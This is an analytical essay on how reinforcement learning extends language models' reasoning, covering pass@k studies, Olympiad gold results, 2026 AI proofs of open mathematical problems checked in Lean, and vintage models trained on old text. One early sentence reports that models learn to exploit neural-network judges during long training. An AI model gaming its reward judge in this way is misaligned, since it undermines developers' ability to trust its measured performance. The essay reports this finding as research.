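Much of AlphaZero's success depended on the properties of board games. The rules of Go make a perfect simulator, so AlphaZero could play millions of games, each with a definite winner. Because it played against itself, its opponent improved at the same rate as it did. But a fixed set of questions becomes too easy as a model improves, and people have to find harder ones.

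Most real-world tasks lack a simulator and a definite winner. A drug developer may wait years to learn whether a treatment works, and can't replay the trial a million times. The checks may also be unreliable. Guo and colleagues didn't use a neural network to judge R1-Zero's reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training. The final R1 needed them for general tasks such as writing, but they were used only in the last 400 rounds.

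Language also offers far more possibilities than Go. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10^470 different 100-token answers. AlphaZero could start from random play because somebody wins even a random game, but random text practically never solves an equation. A language model therefore needs a base model's knowledge to get its first rewards.

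Formal mathematics comes closest to having the advantages of a board game, because a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

### Does it teach the model anything new?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Its evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

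Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Someone who runs the model once will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. But the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%, so the model has a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises the success rate per attempt (pass@1) from 2% to 80%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) hardly changes.

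Yue and colleagues trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and kept another 821 for testing.

| Rounds of training | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
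| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training quadrupled pass@1 on the practice problems, but pass@256 fell on both the practice and test problems. Given 256 attempts at each test problem, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of them than it did before training. After round 150, pass@1 rose much faster on the practice problems than on the test problems, so much of the later improvement didn't carry over to new questions.

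They found the same pattern in other models, in programming and in problems with pictures. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 given enough attempts, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. Distillation, which here meant training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

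Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. Programs are much harder to get right by luck, because they have to pass a set of tests.

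### Replies and newer results

Some researchers replied that Yue and colleagues had stopped training too early. ProRL (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and reported that it could solve problems the base model could not. Others objected that pass@k accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning, and found more improvement when they also required the reasoning to be correct.

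In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) checked whether the published crossovers, where the base model overtakes the trained one as k grows, could be chance. Among nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one crossover passed the statistical test, and it failed once Yang corrected for running several tests. The crossovers could still be real, since tests on 1,000 problems often miss small differences. The limit on answer length also affects the comparison. When Yang capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for a trained version, and every unfinished attempt counted as wrong.

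Yang then gave four trained models more space and 1,060 new competition problems. Two small models, including ProRL's, had real crossovers. ProRL's model was 11.4 percentage points ahead of its base model with one attempt but 2.1 points behind with 128. Longer training had therefore not prevented the loss on these problems. The other two models, with 7 billion parameters each, showed no reliable loss, and one was still slightly ahead of its base model at 128 attempts.

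The average hides large differences between problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Yang found that training improved results on most hard problems, and that the losses came from the 2% to 3% where the model had settled on the same wrong answer almost every time. Low temperatures similarly make a chess model more likely to repeat mistakes that players share.

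Other work suggests that the limit depends on how developers train the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 attempts. In each of three stages, they gave it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then went back to ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The solutions came from outside the model, so this doesn't show that trial and error can discover new methods without help. But a few examples seem to be enough for the model to start producing solutions that reinforcement learning can reward.

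*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that ordinary training makes some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model increasingly loses the ability to solve others. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's. The model learns nothing from a group of failures, but a problem with a 2% success rate produces eight failures in a row about 85% of the time, so the model can still solve it later and learn from that success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a way to protect such problems during training, and most of its benefit came from keeping them solvable.

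*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) agreed with Yue and colleagues, concluding that the training enables a model to solve "essentially no problems" that it couldn't already solve. In its test of a model with 14 billion parameters, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall could be due to a single problem, since the pass@64 figures would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30.

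Yue and colleagues are probably right about the short, standard training they studied. In Yang's own experiments with a small model, all four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. But these results are weak evidence about the leading systems. The run in the table above used less than a tenth as many attempts as DeepSeek's, on a model with about a hundredth of the parameters.

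Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task is long. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right half the time would need about 10^15 attempts to produce the proof. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, about one attempt in 13 will work, even though the model could already do every step. Competition problems are short enough that a base model can solve many of them if it makes enough attempts, so tests on them show little of this effect.

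### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six very hard problems for the best school-age mathematicians in the world. In 2024, AlphaProof and another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a version of Google's Gemini solved five problems perfectly at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, earning a gold-medal score of 35. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the 4.5-hour time limit, and the Olympiad's markers graded them. The system explored several lines of reasoning at once and combined them. Google had given it extra reinforcement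 learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and some general tips.

OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental language model that worked without tools or the internet. Three former medallists marked its proofs. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the result had required going beyond rewards that a program can easily check, because an Olympiad proof runs to several pages. A program can check an AIME answer, which is a single number, but experts can take hours to mark a proof. OpenAI didn't explain its method, but if it found a good way to reward proofs, reinforcement learning isn't limited to tasks with simple answers.

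The date surprised most forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) put the chance of AI reaching gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists put it at 8.6%. Wei himself had predicted in 2021 that models would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, a mark they passed in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that, across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than a simple program that extended the trend. This supports taking trends seriously, although the questions also covered subjects such as climate technology, and many concerned things that change slowly.

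The medal shows that AI reached a very high human standard sooner than expected, but it doesn't show that AI exceeded that standard. The systems' score of 35 was the lowest that earned gold, and neither system solved the sixth problem, which some students did. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing AI directly with the students, because a team of students would do much better if they could work together, take several days or submit only their best attempt. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* answers that almost all school pupils would still score zero with most of that help, and that AI systems can use parallel attempts in real work too.

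*Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that, two months later, Gemini solved a problem at the finals that no university team solved. This is better evidence that a model can exceed people, though it comes from one problem and under a time limit.

### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton see such results as the start of an "era of experience". They argue that good human data is running out, and that new theorems and technologies can't be found in it. They think models should instead learn continuously from the consequences of their actions, as animals do, over months or years.

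Silver and Sutton also criticise rewards that depend on human opinion. A model can learn that a strange-looking cake recipe tastes wonderful if people bake the cake and report how it tastes, but not if an expert scores the recipe by reading it. They call a reward based on such results grounded, and suggest using measures such as exam results, heart rate and the strength of a material. They write that a model that learned only from the experts of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and would need to test its ideas against the world to do better.

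Many of these measures are slow or easy to misuse. A model rewarded for a lower resting heart rate might recommend a drug instead of exercise. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback correct the reward over time. This would help with mistakes that users notice, but it would bring back some of the dependence on human judgement that Silver and Sutton want to remove.

Sutton goes further and considers language models a dead end. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they have no real goal and don't learn from experience once in use. His view follows from his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises the essay's argument that the biggest advances come from machines that learn for themselves with a lot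 of computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together, because learning from text gives a model a much better starting point for learning from experience. R1-Zero is evidence for this. Its base model solved about one AIME problem in six, so training had many successes to reinforce, whereas a network with random weights would fail every time and learn nothing. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also gives a model a goal during training. Sutton's point about learning after release is stronger, since the weights of a model like R1 normally stay fixed while people use it.

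David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to test the more radical view. According to Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, the company uses reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. If this produced a general system, it would show that text was only a convenient place to start. So far, all broadly capable systems have started with text.

### What the extrapolation now starts from

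The strongest systems in mathematics and programming are no longer trained only to predict text, so their results are evidence about text prediction combined with training on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek raised its model's AIME score fivefold without showing it any new human solutions, which shows how much ability text prediction had left unused. If training methods count as an input, this is good evidence for step 3 of the inference, that ability rises as the inputs improve.

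The evidence for step 4, that nothing stops the rise near the human level, is strong only where answers can be checked reliably. In mathematics, R1-Zero came close to the final R1, scoring 77.9% against 79.8% on the AIME. But on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to everyday requests with another model's, it scored 24.7% against R1's 87.6%. Its skill at mathematics did little to help it write answers people like, and DeepSeek had to train that ability separately.

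How far a model trained on problems with checkable answers could exceed people depends on how much intellectual work can be checked, and on how much of what the model learns from that work carries over to work that can't be. Work in mathematics can be checked more reliably than work in any other subject, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

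## The open mathematical problems solved in 2026

An open problem, unlike an exam, can show that a model has surpassed its examiners. Nobody knows the solution in advance, but people can check a proof step by step, and a computer can check it if it is written in a formal language. A model that solves a problem mathematicians have failed to solve for decades has outperformed all of them on that problem.

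AI systems first solved lesser-known open problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how a 23-year-old without advanced training used ChatGPT to prove one of the many conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In May 2026, OpenAI's model resolved a more famous Erdős conjecture, an 80-year-old one about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results in one day. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

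### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis by comparing the primes with a game of chance. In this game, each whole number x has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This predicts about 78,630 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. Up to a trillion, it predicts about 37.6 billion and is off by only about 38,000.

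The hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is a thousand when n is a million and a million when n is a trillion. Computers can confirm this for values of n up to the largest they can count to, but there could always be an exception at a larger n.

The error depends on certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are points in a plane. The further any of these zeros lies from a particular vertical line, the larger the error can be. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis as the claim that they all lie on that line.

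AI had made progress on this twice before November. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, building on decades of human work. TechSpot quoted the number theorist James Maynard, who saw no way for such approaches to prove the full hypothesis. OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). Nobody had proved a limit with any power below 1 before. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

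Maynard may still have been right about the August methods, because the November proof used different ones. Few people expected a proof so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10% chance that at least one more of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a list published in 2000, would be solved by the end of the year.

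### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

As a student, Alpöge planned to attempt the problem decades later, and in the meantime he tried to learn the tools he might need. He says the proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised around 1969 for an easier analogue of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers.

Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on how many solutions an equation can have. Suppose we can build a polynomial of degree 1,000 that has a zero repeated ten times at every solution, as (x − 3)^10 does at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most 100 solutions. Without the repeats, the limit would be 1,000.

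Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but it is hard to find an equivalent of differentiation for whole numbers. Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He planned to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and guided Claude to a setting where they might also work.

Alpöge credits Claude with much of what followed. A theta lift is an existing tool for turning one highly symmetric function into another, and in the proof each lift serves the same purpose as one more repeat. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts to handle primes up to X, so primes up to a million would take a thousand lifts. Alpöge wrote that this line alone would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

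In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved, so Alpöge announced a proof he couldn't yet fully explain.

By this account, a human expert chose the strategy, and the model supplied most of the technical work and at least one idea that astonished him. The proof is therefore weak evidence about what Claude would do alone. The October results are better evidence on that point. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the results in OpenAI's release came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

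### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from fixed rules. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. A written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he found that its first theorem began with the fact that a number other than ½ is either more or less than ½.

A Lean proof can still mislead people if the code proves a slightly different statement from the one they care about, or if it exploits a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day after four checks:

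1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

The fourth check matters because past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as Aaronson notes. Two of the checkers used here come with a proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

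The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The theorems include the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

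We can therefore be confident that the theorem is true, but so far we have little understanding of why. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leader of the effort to put mathematics into Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove any of them outright.

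### A proof that experts have understood

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, but its proof is easier to assess because specialists have worked through it. The conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed in 2009, concerns how many bits of its input a computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question.

If a quantum computer reads its input T times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably from input to input, at least one bit must be influential, meaning that flipping it changes the result noticeably on average. For example, no single bit has much influence on the average of a million bits, but that average hardly varies, because it is nearly always close to one half.

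An ordinary computer can then simulate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, computes the remaining polynomial, and repeats until no influential bit is left. By then the answer hardly depends on the unread bits. So on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The result doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithms, such as Shor's method for factoring large numbers, which exploit structure in the input.

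A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by showing that a polynomial of degree d has a bit with influence of at least about 1/d^6. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Claude model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he doesn't know how much the startup's own software added to the model. The proof has a Lean certificate, and four researchers at MIT and Stanford have written an exposition of it.

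Some researchers had built their whole research programmes around this problem. Yet Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given more years. This suggests that the system was much faster than the experts but didn't have ideas they couldn't have had.

### Counting the solved problems

Individual successes could be lucky or carefully selected. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, also posted on the forum LessWrong, looked at the whole field instead. He ranked open problems by how often titles and abstracts in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical papers, mentioned them, then counted how many AI alone or people with heavy AI help had solved.

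| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems were therefore solved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four, in 1984 and 2008. The increase is so large that two limitations of the count matter little: mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem rather than how hard it is, and a few of the proofs may turn out to be flawed.

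Binder found that explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that language models are not mainly good at finding counterexamples, as some people had suspected in the summer. Finding a counterexample can depend more on a lucky search than on a deep argument.

The October release had a similar share of counterexamples. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 78 among the release's 372 problems, or 21%. They also report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made no publishable progress on roughly nine out of ten. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

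### Beyond restating what people know

These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can only restate what people already know, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to repeat.

Many experts had expected a different answer to one of the problems. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n^3 steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81, and researchers have wanted to know the lowest possible exponent ever since. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. Doubling n therefore multiplies the number of steps in the best possible method by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent were 2. Aaronson had expected that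 proving any exponent above 2 would be nearly as hard as P versus NP, the central open question of computer science.

A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns two formulas that look almost identical, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant stays fairly easy to compute, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved a stronger bound on this growth than OpenAI did.

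### Better thinking, or a great deal of it?

A system could solve old problems by having better ideas than mathematicians, or by having ordinary ideas very quickly and in huge numbers. In Bostrom's terms, only the first kind of system would be a quality superintelligence.

The length of a proof is a poor way to distinguish them, even though a person can't hold 17 million lines in mind, because length depends heavily on how someone writes the proof. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon that a Lean project took 240 million lines to check the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10^8, which involves no deep idea. And five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the full proof that cut it from 17 million lines to 76,000. Even a proof that stayed long after such rewriting wouldn't settle the matter, since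 around a hundred mathematicians with ordinary human minds produced the more than 10,000 pages that classify the finite simple groups.

New concepts would be stronger evidence. In March, Tao had said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador argues that existing kinds of mathematics were apparently enough for the proof. He compares Claude's approach with that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could.

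Zador says he isn't a mathematician. The comparison with Deep Blue seems wrong to me in one respect, or at least needs much more support, because a chess position has around 35 legal moves, while a proof can continue in more ways than any computer could list.

A search through proofs can succeed only if something guides it towards the few promising steps, and the ability to recognise those steps is a large part of what people mean by mathematical talent.

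The clearest report of a new concept comes from a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in OpenAI's October release. The conjecture says that certain optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using. She sent these messages on the first evening, and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist. Her account is still evidence against the abstraction barrier, the idea that systems trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones.

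Roman Sauer has a trick that replaces a geometric shape with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He told Proofs and Prompts that it appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

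Both comments point to the models' breadth of knowledge. A mathematician may know a few fields well, but a model has read about all of them and can try a tool from one on a problem in another. Abreu and colleagues showed a weak version of this using made-up experts. Their models could sometimes combine two facts when no single expert knew both, while the 2026 proofs combine far more than two.

Speed alone doesn't explain the October results. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each took 1 to 20 million tokens. Someone talking at 150 words a minute would need between two weeks and ten months full-time to say that much. Yet the whole profession had been solving only about 1% of the leading problems each year, and OpenAI's model made progress on 9% of its list. The lists differ, so the comparison is loose, but a merely competent mathematician with a few months for each problem would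 surely do worse. Great breadth could explain much of the difference, and better ideas the rest.

We can't use early reactions to tell the two apart, because for now astonishment mostly reflects what mathematicians had expected. The mathematician Kit Yates suggests that the Riemann proof may be a "Move 37" moment, named after a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake (Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But Go players could study that move within hours, while almost nobody has yet understood the Riemann proof.

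Better evidence will come if specialists digest the proofs and reuse their concepts elsewhere, as they did with the best human ideas. It would also help to know whether people were close to the same results. Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, had written a draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The draft, more than 900 pages long, became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. If it can be repaired, one determined person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI.

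The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the AI results aren't really proofs, because a proof has to give people insight. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on how capable the systems are. Whether or not the results count as proofs, the systems established truths that people had failed to establish. The objection does identify a skill they lack, because a great mathematician would also have explained the idea.

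### What remains unsolved

Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts two more solved this year. That leaves P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the mass gap in Yang–Mills theory. Binder's top 100 also contains far more unsolved problems than AI has solved.

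The search for unusual elliptic curves shows a limit in more detail. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1. Given a few solutions where x and y are fractions, a simple geometric rule produces others. The curve's rank is the number of independent solutions it has, counting only those from which the rule can produce infinitely many others. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high.

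The previous record had stood for 18 years when people found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29. In August 2026, Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that the search took days. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) announced that the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

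Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, presented the race in November as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches pushed a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006 further and faster, but didn't replace it with a better one or settle whether ranks have a maximum. Fast, human-level thinking would produce results like these. They came in the same months as the Riemann proof, so the systems' advantage over humans evidently varies a great deal even within number theory.

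### Whether the skill carries over

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams, who quotes him, also considers the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. People have misjudged such signs before. In the 1950s, some researchers expected that a machine that played excellent chess would have captured the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue played excellent chess and could do nothing else.

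Mathematics suits text-only language models unusually well because its definitions, theorems and proofs are all written down. A model can learn the subject from text without missing much, whereas a surgeon or a diplomat relies on a lot of knowledge that nobody has recorded.

A computer can also check a proof completely, which gives training a reliable reward and lets developers discard wrong answers afterwards. AI proofs without such a check have been less reliable. Only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and within days the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Aaronson noted in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. A computer can't check a historian's explanation or a company's strategy in this way, and errors in them may go unnoticed for years.

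Finally, a model can practise mathematics without physical experiments, so it can try a thousand approaches to a proof overnight. In a field like biology, a much better mind might choose better experiments but still have to wait for cells to grow.

There is some evidence in the other direction. Binder points out that companies justify spending on these models mainly by the models' value for coding and other paid work, and that mathematical skill is largely a side effect. If so, training aimed mostly at other things produced a model that could solve famous open problems, which is a considerable transfer of ability. But programming shares much of what makes mathematics easy to train on, so ability should transfer between them much more easily than from either to medicine or politics. Current models also did noticeably worse when Epoch AI gave them its own everyday research work.

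The mathematical results are therefore most informative about fields where people can state a problem exactly and test an answer easily, such as theoretical computer science, cryptography and parts of software engineering. Some work on improving AI systems also fits this description, and Williams notes that it resembles the kind of mathematical optimisation that the models now excel at.

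## Models trained only on old books, and the Einstein test

The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 answered questions mathematicians had already written down, but some of the most admired science began with somebody working out what to ask. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, thinks solving a conjecture isn't enough, and that AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own, as a new Einstein would.

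To check this, he proposed on 17 February 2026 training a system with a knowledge cutoff of about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (*Fireside Chat*, Indian Institute of Science transcript, 2026). He said that today's systems couldn't do it and that success was still a few years away.

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter bends space and time, and a falling object follows the straightest path available. Newton had instead described gravity as a force that pulls objects towards each other across empty space.

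Current models can derive general relativity because they were trained on hundreds of textbooks that derive it, so it is hard to tell whether they could have discovered it. A vintage model is trained only on text written before a chosen date, so it can't recall ideas first written down later. If a model trained on text from before 1915 produced general relativity, and no later text had leaked into its training data, it would have discovered the theory itself.

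David Benrimoh and colleagues had made a related proposal in *The Einstein Test* (2025), and they later worked out a procedure. A committee picks a historical breakthrough, collects what people knew before it, and describes the problem scientists faced at the time. The system may ask for experimental results, and a team of experts supplies any that the equipment of the time could have produced. This is fairer than a test on books alone, since physicists had laboratories. The problem must be worded carefully, because asking for a theory in which gravity is a kind of geometry would give away most of the answer.

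Hassabis treats a pass as a sign of human-level general intelligence, whereas *The Einstein Test* treats it as a strong signal of superintelligence. The human record favours the second reading, since hardly any of the thousands of physicists and mathematicians working in 1911 got near general relativity. A machine that fails the test could therefore still be a better physicist than most professors.

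### How much was left to find in 1911

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), a paper on what language models lack, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind retraces Einstein's thinking about gravity. In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, which covers observers moving at constant speed but leaves out gravity. Two years later, while writing a review article, he had what he called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are the same thing within a small enough region, and he included this idea, the equivalence principle, in the review.

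| Date | Step | In print by the end of 1911? |
|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Special relativity | Yes |
| 1907 | Equivalence of gravity and acceleration | Yes |
| 1912 | Gravity as curved space and time | No |
| 1913 | A first set of equations, which were wrong | No |
| November 1915 | The correct equations, which also explain Mercury's orbit | No |

A 1911 cutoff therefore makes the test easier than it sounds, because the model could read Einstein's happiest thought in a journal. It would still need the idea of curvature and a great deal of mathematics, but mathematicians had already developed the mathematics for other purposes. Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann helped him with it in 1912, and within months the two had almost the right equations. They rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. The mistake delayed Einstein by two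 years, and a system that is good at checking calculations might have avoided it. Moving the cutoff to 1906 would make the test much harder.

### A model from 1930

The largest vintage model so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court judgments, and chose that date because American copyright had expired on everything older. GPT-3 was trained on about the same amount of text but has 13 times as many parameters.

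To test how training on old text affects a model, the researchers also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and computing power. The twin did better on average, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

The most interesting test is whether talkie can program in Python, since nobody in 1930 had seen a digital computer. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models of several sizes a few example Python functions and 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, but they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In the best one, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by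 moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

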